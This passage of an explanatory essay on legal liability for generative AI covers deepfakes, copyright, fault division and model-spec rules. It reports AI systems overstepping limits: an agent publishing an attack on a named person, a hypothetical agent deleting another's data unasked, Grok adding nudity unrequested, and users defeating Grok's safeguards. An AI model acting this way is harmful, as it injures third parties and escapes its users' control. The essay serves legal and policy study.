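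Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, would protect more users than this. He imagines an elderly blogger who uses AI, perhaps unknowingly, to gather news on a niche topic, and posts a scandalous story that the AI made up, which goes viral. He proposes that users be liable only for intentional or reckless wrongs, not for negligence, which would also push companies to guard against careless use. That seems right for a blogger who didn't know AI was involved. As a general rule it goes too far, because it removes the usual incentive to check a source before accusing someone of a crime. It would also leave some victims without compensation if a court excused the user under Pearson's rule and the company because of its disclaimers.

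Who is answerable also depends on whether the AI gives an answer or writes a draft. An AI Overview can damage a reputation as soon as someone reads it. A draft that begins "the lid cut my hand" misleads nobody while only the user can see it, because the user knows whether it is true. Holyoak was right that the user's decision to post is therefore important. But people who write a libel for someone else to publish can share liability for it, and a review app is meant to write text for posting. The company's position weakens as its records give clearer evidence that customers are posting made-up claims.

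An AI agent that publishes its own work, like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh, removes the draft stage. Unless the user requires approval for any post that names a person, the only checks on the text are any that the companies built into the system.

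## Who is answerable for an image or copy made from a short prompt?

A sexualised image of a real person, unlike an unposted review, can wrong that person as soon as it exists, and an unlicensed copy of a song can infringe copyright even if the user never shares it. The user's chance to delete a bad draft therefore matters less here, and responsibility depends more on who made the image or copy.

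### Two episodes with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and people can use it on his social network X. In August 2025, xAI released a video tool with a "spicy" setting. The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes reporter Jess Weatherbed's test of the tool. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025), she asked for Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella music festival and selected "spicy". The tool produced nude video of Swift, which Weatherbed had not requested.

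Selecting "spicy" is a vague instruction. xAI chose the word and decided what selecting it would do, and a new user might have expected a daring costume. Someone who selects it again after seeing the first result is asking for nudity about as clearly as if they had typed the word.

The second episode began around 29 December 2025, when Musk announced that X users could edit posted pictures with Grok. Many users explicitly asked it to undress real people. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to depict children. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X responded that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

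Regulators and courts have acted mainly over xAI's January images, where users asked for the nudity, rather than the August ones, where the system added it unasked. This suggests that a company's responsibility doesn't simply rise with how much its system decides for itself. The scale of the January images partly explains the focus on them, but not why regulators and courts went after the company as well as the users.

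### What regulators and courts have done since

Users can also be held responsible. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, and the same legislation made it a separate offence to request one, so a prosecutor doesn't have to settle whether the person or the machine "created" the picture.

xAI has even sued a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes its July 2026 complaint against Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man already facing charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and so broke its terms of service. At the time, xAI was defending itself in several courts against people who blamed the company for what Grok made.

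One of those cases was in Amsterdam, where Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, asked a judge to ban such images. xAI argued that the user makes the image and "uses Grok as a tool". The judge granted the ban in March 2026, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images. xAI and two X companies each face penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, if they break the order.

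The judge said the ban was justified whether or not the companies were liable for the images, so Tech Policy Press goes too far in describing the ruling as a rejection of xAI's argument that liability lay with users. An order to stop depends on who can stop the harm, which is an easier question than who should pay for harm already done. The judge also found it plausible that the companies were culpably contributing to a climate of abuse, but only for an interim ruling.

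The companies also damaged their own case. They claimed that Grok could no longer produce child abuse images, while arguing that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance. On the day their lawyers categorically denied that Grok still allowed non-consensual intimate images, Offlimits used it to make a sexualised video from a real person's photograph, and Grok did not check for consent.

Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is suing xAI for damages in England over misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that she alleges Grok's system prompt placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and instructed it to "assume good intent". She also alleges that one video of her contained elements no user had requested. If she is right, the January episode was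 partly like the August one, because even an explicit request leaves some details to the system. xAI had not filed a defence by July 2026.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users, then misled the public about the fixes (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company, which has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly against "bad actors". This is a poor answer to the claim that it misled the public, because the company itself made the statements.

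Regulators have moved slowly. In January 2026, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The investigation was still open in early December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, pointed out that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, also opened an investigation in January and published an update on it in October (Ofcom, 2026).

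The EU has passed a ban on "nudification" tools that applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems sold for making such images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against them. A company that sells a system without those measures can break the law even if users explicitly requested every harmful image. The ban also covers deployers, but the EU's AI Act does not count individuals who use AI for personal purposes as deployers, so national criminal law has to deal with most users.

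### When carrying out an order is no excuse

A painter who accepts a commission for a sexual picture of the customer's neighbour can't defend himself by saying he painted exactly what the customer ordered. Both he and the customer are fully responsible. The same reasoning applies to xAI in January because, although the company never saw the individual requests, it decided which kinds Grok would refuse.

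If a user dictates "this blender cut my hand" to a review app, the app's owner has a good defence because the claim could be true. A request to undress a stranger in a photograph is different because the wrong is apparent from the request. Instructing an AI to assume good intent is sensible for ambiguous questions about medicines or locks, but it is hard to think of a good intent behind most requests to undress a stranger.

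Following an instruction excuses a company only if the instruction gave little sign of the harm. A user who disguises a request or defeats a reasonable filter bears much of the responsibility, and xAI alleges that Harwood did this. The company's excuse weakens again if it knows about the workaround and does nothing. Virginia alleges that users openly traded ways around Grok's limits and that the companies failed to respond promptly.

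### Who makes the copy?

American copyright law has a version of the argument that Grok is only a tool. A person can infringe copyright directly without knowing it or wanting to, but courts require "volitional conduct", meaning that the defendant's own act must have caused the copying.

In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a former Scientology minister had posted some of the church's texts to an online discussion group, and the copyright owners sued Netcom, which connected his bulletin board to the internet. Netcom's computers had copied the posts automatically, as they copied everything. The judge compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier that the public can use, and held that Netcom had not directly infringed the copyrights.

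*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) extended the rule to a video recorder whose hard drives were at the cable company instead of in the customer's home. The customer picked a programme and pressed "record", and the company's computers stored it. A federal appeals court held that the customer made the copy. It distinguished asking an employee to copy something from giving a command to a machine that "automatically obeys commands".

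AI companies would like to be treated as the cable company was. When music publishers sued Anthropic because Claude had reproduced song lyrics, Anthropic argued in January 2024 that the publishers had caused the copying themselves by prompting for it. The comparison with the recorder is partly reasonable because a person who asks for the words of a particular song has chosen what to copy.

The comparison with a video recorder works much less well when the system interprets the request. A recorder copies the program the viewer selects. Warner Bros. Discovery, which sued the image generator Midjourney in September 2025, alleges that a prompt for a classic comic-book superhero battle produced pictures of characters such as Superman and Batman. If the allegation is true, the user asked for a kind of scene and the system selected somebody else's characters to put in it.

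The cable company also needed its customer to choose the programme before anything was copied, whereas an AI company has chosen what to train on before any customer writes a prompt. Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar distinction in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), a case about television over the internet. He wrote that a copy shop doesn't choose what its customers copy, while a video-on-demand service selects the films it offers. A model trained on millions of comics resembles both, but the superhero case is closer to video on demand.

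An AI company that wins on volitional conduct could still be liable under American law for encouraging a user's infringement. The copyright owner would then have to prove more about what the company intended.

### Lyrics in Munich, watermarks in London

A German court held OpenAI responsible on almost the same facts as the lyrics case against Anthropic. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of nine German songs in answer to simple requests. According to DW, OpenAI argued that its models do not store copies and that any responsibility for the outputs lay with the users who asked for them. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich rejected both arguments. It thought the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence.

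Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court based its reasoning on what OpenAI had done before any user typed anything. OpenAI selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them, and was responsible for the models' design and for what they memorised. BananaIP adds that, according to the judgment, control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but simple prompts are not enough. Someone who pasted in half a song and tried twenty tricks to extract the rest would be much closer to having that control.

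These users asked for the lyrics, so the system was not filling a gap as it was with the superheroes. But there is nothing wrong with asking for lyrics, which many websites provide under licence. The use of the lyrics was unlawful because OpenAI had no licence, which only it could have obtained. The harmful feature can therefore come from the company even when users get exactly what they requested.

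Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court largely upheld GEMA's claims against OpenAI for an injunction, information and damages over lyrics its models had copied. The court dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The judgment was not final, and the European Audiovisual Observatory thought an appeal very likely.

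A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a similar attempt to blame users in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes added distorted versions of the Getty Images or iStock watermark to its pictures, and Getty sued for trade mark infringement. Stability argued that users' prompts caused the marks. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held Stability responsible because it had trained the model and could have filtered watermarked pictures out of the training data, which no user could do.

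A watermark is an unusually clear case, because hardly anyone who wants a picture wants another company's name on it. The ruling is also narrow. Getty proved infringement only for a few examples from early versions of the model, and the judge called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". She did not decide who makes a copy when a user asks for one, because Getty had dropped its claim that the pictures themselves infringed copyright.

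### Too little control to be an author?

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of what they generate with AI. One of its examples was a long prompt for a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system did not follow some of the instructions, and it filled in the cat's breed, colouring and pose. It also gave the cat a human hand. Users can still hold copyright in work of their own that remains visible in the output, and in any creative changes they make to it.

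A user accused of infringement might argue that if they had too little control over the picture to be its author, they also had too little to be an infringer.

A user can have too little control over an image to be its author and still infringe copyright, because authorship and infringement require control over different things. An author has to determine how a work expresses an idea, while an infringer only has to cause a copy of someone else's expression. A person who photocopies a novel infringes its copyright without becoming an author. Someone who types "Batman eating an apple" leaves the pose, the lighting and the skyline to the system, so they probably aren't the author of the result, but they did specify Batman, a character that belongs to somebody else.

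The Copyright Office compared revising a prompt over and over to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. A hundred attempts therefore don't make the user an author. But if the user made those attempts to get a more accurate Batman, they are strong evidence that the user was responsible for the copying.

The argument does have some force for the person who asked only for a superhero battle. They had no control over whether Batman, the one infringing element, appeared, and that is a good reason to say that they did not cause the copying. Their lack of control over the rest of the picture is irrelevant.

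This excuse covers only the making of the picture. If the same person prints it on T-shirts and sells them, they choose to make and distribute new copies. Failing to recognise the character would not be a defence in the United States, where a court held George Harrison liable in 1976 for subconsciously copying another song. A court can, however, reduce the damages for an innocent infringer.

The company doesn't become the author just because the user isn't one. American law requires a human author, so a picture of Batman made from a short prompt may have no author even if the user, the company or both infringed copyright by making it. This resembles the asymmetry between credit and blame, and it has a practical reason. Everyone is free to use a new picture of a cat that nobody owns, but the artist bears the loss when nobody is held responsible for an unlicensed copy.

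## How is fault divided among user, company and victim?

When several people's carelessness contributes to one injury, an American jury usually assigns each of them a percentage of the fault. The judge then works out what each one owes. States have different rules for this, and which one applies can matter more to the victim than the percentages.

Suppose a user follows an app's recipe for blending boiling stock, and the soup scalds a guest, who sues for negligence. The guest's losses come to $100,000. The jury assigns 10% of the fault to the guest, who leaned over the blender after the user told them to stand back. It assigns 55% to the company that deployed the app and 35% to the user, who has no money or insurance.

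### From percentages to money

Under contributory negligence, which Maryland and a few other states still use, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing. Most states use comparative negligence, which deducts the victim's share, so the guest could recover up to $90,000. Many of these states also have a cut-off, either a 50% bar, which denies recovery to a victim who bears half the fault or more, or a 51% bar, which still lets a victim who bears exactly half recover half the damages. Under either bar, one percentage point of fault at the cut-off can change the award by about $50,000.

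The user's lack of money is a separate problem, and states disagree about who should bear the loss:

- **Several liability.** Each defendant pays only its own share. The company pays $55,000, and the guest never gets the user's $35,000.
- **Joint and several liability.** The guest can collect the full $90,000 from any defendant who is at fault. The company can then ask the user to repay $35,000, but this user can't.
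- **Joint and several liability with a 51% threshold.** A defendant has to cover the others only if it bears most of the fault. At 55% the company owes $90,000. At 50% it would owe $50,000.

Some courts instead divide an insolvent defendant's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two California cases from 1983 that did this, one of which counted the victim among the remaining parties. Under that approach, the company would pay about $84,600 and the guest would bear the rest.

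Joint and several liability can be harsh, since a company that is 1% at fault may owe nearly the whole loss if no one else can pay. Kaiserman's principle that wrongdoers should pay only for what they contributed favours several liability. But when the user can't pay, someone else has to bear the user's share, and in this case several liability leaves it with the guest, who was the least at fault. This problem is likely to be common with AI, because many users are individuals with far less money than the company behind the system.

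### A third of the fault for Tesla

The best-known American verdict that divides fault between the user of an automated system and its maker followed a car crash. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but McGee was supposed to watch the road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 miles an hour, although Autopilot's limit on that road was 45. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

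McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. In three months with the car, he had already received 23 "strikeouts" for not paying attention. He would often pull over, put the car into park and back into drive, and continue with Autopilot on.

Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted him. In its manual, the company told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but it let Autopilot run on roads like this one. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. The plaintiffs argued that McGee had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. They also pointed to a Tesla commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee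 had seen it.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. McGee received a share even though he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, according to CarComplaints.com's *Benavides v. Tesla*. Under several liability, a defendant owes only its own share of the compensatory damages, so Tesla owed $42.57 million of the roughly $129 million total. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

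Tesla argued that McGee's recklessness was the only cause, and that carmakers shouldn't have to insure against the harm done by drivers like him. Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending. In a July 2026 brief, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive award to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

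Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found McGee mostly responsible and still awarded punitive damages against Tesla. These findings are consistent because the percentages of fault divide the cost of the injuries, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, however careless McGee was. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to punish is a fair question for the appeal.

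Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame. *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a bystander. This may have mattered a great deal, because if a jury blames only the driver, a bystander can collect only what the driver can pay.

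### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that when an automated system fails, people too readily blame the human nearest to it. She calls this the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Investigators and the press concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

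The cook who types "soup in blender" and trusts the recipe is a better example than McGee, who had a clear view and a working brake. The guest watched the cook seal the lid, but the company had made its decisions about safety warnings months earlier, out of sight.

### Where does the AI's share of the blame go?

Nobody can sue an AI, so real verdict forms don't list it. Jurors who think the AI did something wrong have to assign that blame to somebody else or drop it. Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment to see where the blame would go.

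The study recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants, and taught them a simplified negligence test covering lack of care, causation and foreseeability. Each then judged two of four stories, all ending in an unintended loss of $100,000.

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares recordings of her pleading for help. An unknown scammer uses one to get money from her husband.
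- **Weight-loss plan.** A man asks an AI for a diet and passes it to a friend, adding his own advice to fast. The friend has a kidney condition, ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor, and lands in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished book to an AI for feedback. The company trains its system on the file, strangers extract long passages, and the novelist loses a book deal.
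- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password to a server and tells it, "Fix my restaurant's website; it has been slow all week!" The server is full, so the agent deletes old orders without asking. Most of them belong to a neighbour's electronics shop.

The data-loss story is the closest to the cases of vague instructions discussed so far. The restaurant owner gave the agent a goal, and the agent chose a destructive way to reach it. But the victim had set up the shared server, left the files unlabelled and ignored two emails recommending backups.

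In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks on both of their stories, 69 (about 36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The AI received some fault in 37% of answers about the data loss but fewer than 10% of answers about the diet, where its advice was safe. One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately because it wasn't directly involved. People's tendency to see minds in everyday AI systems was only weakly related to how much fault they gave the AI.

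In the second phase, the researchers told participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, then asked them to divide the fault again among the user, company and victim. Three participants had initially given the same answer about the manuscript, assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

One participant moved all 15 of the AI's points to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. Nguyen and colleagues use this as the baseline for what they call absolute leakage, the part of the AI's share that goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. A second participant moved 7 of the 15 points to the company, 6 to the user and 2 to the victim, so 8 points leaked. The company ended with 47%, the user with 41% and the victim with 12%.

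But that participant may not have judged anyone more harshly. Without the AI, the remaining shares add up to only 85%, and scaling them up to 100% gives almost exactly the second participant's numbers. Proportional leakage, the stricter measure, counts only the fault that the victim or user receives beyond this scaling. By that measure, the second participant's answer shows no leakage. The third participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The victim's share is about 13 points higher than scaling alone would make it, and the user's is about 4 points higher. The company's share also fell from 40% to 30%, although the only new information was that the AI couldn't be at fault.

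Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had put fault on the AI, or 73%, by the absolute measure. By the proportional measure it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%. (The researchers left out two answers that had given the AI all the fault, because there was nothing to scale.)

The gap comes from different assumptions about who was responsible for the AI's share of the fault in the first place. Under absolute leakage, the company should answer for everything its AI does, much as an employer answers for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues mention a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two, but they don't insist that AI companies be treated the same way. That treatment would suit the data-loss agent, which the company could easily have built to ask before deleting files. It would suit MJ Rathbun less well, because the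 user gave that agent its personality file and let it publish posts the user hadn't read. Under proportional leakage, the AI is treated like a bankrupt defendant whose share everyone else must absorb. That seems too generous to the company, which designed and sold the AI. Still, 27% is the safer estimate of how often participants actually shifted blame towards the victim or user.

### What the leak costs

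The participant who moved all the AI's fault to the company divided fault the same way as the jury in the soup case. The table shows what the victim would receive under each of the three participants' divisions if the user had no money. The percentages are in the order victim, company, user.

| Rule | 10 / 55 / 35 | 12 / 47 / 41 | 25 / 30 / 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
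| Joint and several, 51% threshold | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |

Under the third participant's division of fault, the victim would recover $25,000 less than under the first's if liability is several, and $15,000 less if it is joint and several. Joint and several liability makes up for blame shifted to the user, because the company has to cover the user's share anyway, but not for blame shifted to the victim, which reduces the total award. In a state with contributory negligence, the victim would get nothing under any participant's division.

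The second participant only scaled up the remaining shares, which the stricter measure doesn't count as a leak. But the company's share ended up below the 51% threshold, so the victim would lose $43,000.

These results have serious limits. No group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may be second thoughts rather than effects of removing the AI. The 97 answers came from only 74 people. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and each worked alone from a short written story, without witnesses, lawyers or other jurors. Participants were also told, as fact, things that the parties would dispute in court. In the data-loss story, for example, they read that the company was not required to check who owned the data on the server.

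Other studies suggest that people's answers about blame depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and others in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. People who assign the user a large share of the fault may therefore not want the user to pay the same share of the compensation.

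Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and an automated system shared the driving. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The split in *Benavides* looks similar, although the jury was judging a company and had heard weeks of evidence. A later study by Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers across the situations it tested, so people don't always blame machines less.

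### Do jurors adjust the percentages to suit the result?

A juror who knows that one percentage point of fault could cost the victim all compensation has a reason to lower the victim's share. In the third phase of their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues taught a third of the participants about comparative negligence and several liability, which have no cut-off. Everyone else learned one rule with a cut-off: contributory negligence, the 50% bar, or joint and several liability with or without the 51% threshold. All participants then divided the fault again while a calculator showed the dollar result of each division.

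Participants rarely crossed a cut-off. They did so in 10 of 258 answers after learning about one, and in 3 of 131 answers in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together they shifted the outcome in the victim's favour by 3.9 percentage points, an effect only narrowly distinguishable from zero.

None of the participants who crossed and gave a reason mentioned the money. One raised the company's share for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming, with no support in the story, that the company had led the editor to think the file would be safe. Another cut a victim's share from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". Real juries may do this more often. Eli Best and John Donohue found in 2012 that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim in states with a 51% bar than in states with no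 bar, though the states may differ in other ways.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for cases in which two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and unintentionally cause a single, indivisible harm. Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability, already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The European Union's new product rules also allow joint and several liability when more than one business is liable for the same damage. Under the proposal, victims would no longer lose compensation when blame shifts from the AI to a user who can't pay. The experiment also suggests that jurors would rarely find a blameless company at fault just to make it pay.

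That last reassurance is weaker than it seems because the researchers did not tell participants whether the user in each story could pay. A user who can't pay is the main reason a sympathetic juror would want to find the company 1% at fault. The training did include examples of users with no money, but a juror looking at an injured person and an obviously poor defendant would feel more pressure.

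The proposal would also have no effect in the 23 cases where blame shifted only to the victim. It covers careless users as well as companies, so if an AI start-up goes bankrupt, a user who owns a house and bears 5% of the fault could owe almost the whole loss. Limiting the exception to companies would avoid this and still address the problem Nguyen and colleagues found.

### Two state laws

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail for that reason alone. The person who ran the agent MJ Rathbun, as a user, could not rely on the agent's independence in a California court either.

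AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI, but it doesn't specify who bears the AI's share of the fault. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. A company that can't blame the AI therefore has more reason to blame the user's prompt.

Colorado's 2026 law on automated decision-making requires courts to divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination claims over consequential decisions that the technology materially influenced. The law replaced the state's earlier AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a landlord turns down a tenant because of a biased scoring tool, for example, the landlord and the company that built the tool would each answer for their own part. The rule doesn't cover the scalded guest or the deleted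 orders, because neither case involves discrimination.

### What the terms of service can change

A company can use its terms of service to shift some of a loss to the user. A warranty disclaimer makes it harder for the user to hold the company liable if the product doesn't work. A liability cap limits what the company owes the user, often to a small sum, and an indemnity requires the user to reimburse the company if someone else sues it.

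Pandit and colleagues found that all six services they examined disclaimed warranties and gave no assurance of accuracy, even to paying customers. The companies promised 30 days' notice before changing the terms, but they asked users to take responsibility for the output of a service that could change without notice. Pandit and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 13 providers by Edwards and others, which found that the terms put the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content on the user unconditionally.

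The company's terms don't bind the scalded guest, because a contract takes away a person's rights only if that person agreed to it, and the guest never did. If two parties could sign away a stranger's claim, any careless business could escape liability by making a deal with its customers. The guest can therefore sue the company as if the terms didn't exist.

The terms can still matter after the guest has been paid. If the company pays the full $90,000 under joint and several liability, it could ordinarily ask the user for their $35,000 share. With a broad indemnity, it could also try to recover the other $55,000, which would make the user pay for the company's carelessness. American courts tend to read such clauses narrowly, and European consumer law can make an unfair term unenforceable. An indemnity also mostly affects users with assets, because the company can't collect from a user who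 has no money.

Terms may also serve as evidence. A specific warning that the user read and ignored can increase the user's share of fault, as Tesla's instructions to keep watching the road probably did for McGee, though he still bore only 67% of the fault. A company that warns against a dangerous use but still lets its product be used that way has shown that it foresaw the danger.

A victim who didn't give the AI the instruction may still have accepted the company's terms for another reason. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had mixed up his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with a similar name. His complaint was about what Bing told other people, but he had agreed to Microsoft's terms as a customer, and in October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland paused his lawsuit and sent the dispute to private arbitration.

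## What care should an AI system take when an instruction is unclear?

If the cooking app had asked whether the stock was hot, nobody would have had to divide the fault for the scalding soup. Human agents sometimes have a legal duty to ask about an obvious ambiguity, and AI companies have begun to write similar standards for their models. Two public examples are Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both describe intended behaviour, and both companies admit that their models don't always behave that way.

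### Harm that nobody asked for

Askell and colleagues distinguish instructed behaviors, which a user or business explicitly requested, from uninstructed ones, which Claude carries out on its own judgment. "Uninstructed behaviors are generally held to a higher standard than instructed behaviors", they write. They also treat harm Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that happens through someone else's free choice.

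They illustrate each rule by comparing two people, both of whom may have behaved wrongly. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

The two rules combine to give four versions of the blender review:

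| | The system publishes the claim | The user chooses to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody asked for the injury** | An agent invents a cut hand and posts the review | An app invents a cut hand in a draft |
| **The user dictated the injury** | An agent posts the user's lie | An app polishes the user's lie |

The agent that invents an injury and posts it does worst under both rules, and the app that polishes a lie does best. The constitution doesn't rank the other two, the app that drafts an invented injury and the agent that posts a dictated one. The invented draft seems worse, even though a person can still stop it, because the dictated injury could be real, while the app had no basis for the one it added.

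The adviser example makes the first rule look stronger than it is. The client who orders the bad investment is also the one who loses the money, so the order works partly as consent. When the harm falls on a third party who hasn't consented, such as the blender's maker, an instruction gives the system at most some reason to think that the act is legitimate or the claim is true. Askell and colleagues do list consent as a separate factor, along with how likely, severe, widespread and reversible the harm is.

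They also hold that when someone gives false context to get help, "at least part of the responsibility for resulting harm shifts to them". This applies to a user who falsely tells the app that the lid cut their hand, and the app acts reasonably if it relies on a plausible story. The user who typed only a name gave the app no story, so this argument doesn't shift any responsibility to them.

### The same message from a thousand people

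Claude usually can't verify who is asking or why. Askell and colleagues therefore suggest imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message, which makes Claude's responses "more like policies than individual choices". If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most senders are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. Claude should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help.

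The exercise also works for vague requests. Suppose 1,000 people type the blender's name and "review" into a general chatbot. Perhaps 700 are typing as they would into a search engine and want to know whether to buy it. Another 250 own one and want help writing about it, and 50 want fake praise or fake complaints. If the chatbot invents a customer's story, only the 50 get what they wanted. The story is useless to the 700, and the 250 have to remove the false details. A summary of published reviews, with an offer to help write a review, would serve both of these groups. In an app that only writes reviews, few people would be asking whether to buy the blender, but an invented story would still suit the fakers better than the owners.

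### OpenAI's rules on intent, assumptions and side effects

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Taken alone, this requirement could permit a model to do almost anything it predicted its user would like.

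In a Model Spec passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users didn't anticipate, but that one which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Likewise, an agent seeking a refund for a blender could suggest a bad review to put pressure on the seller, but it shouldn't post one just because the user would probably approve.

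KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should state its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action is costly. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed.

The model also has to distinguish what a user told it from what it inferred, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. It "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". This matters for vague requests because a system with a memory will look there for the missing details. If the user mentioned last month that they had cut their hand slicing bread, a blender review that includes a cut hand would wrongly blame the blender for a real injury.

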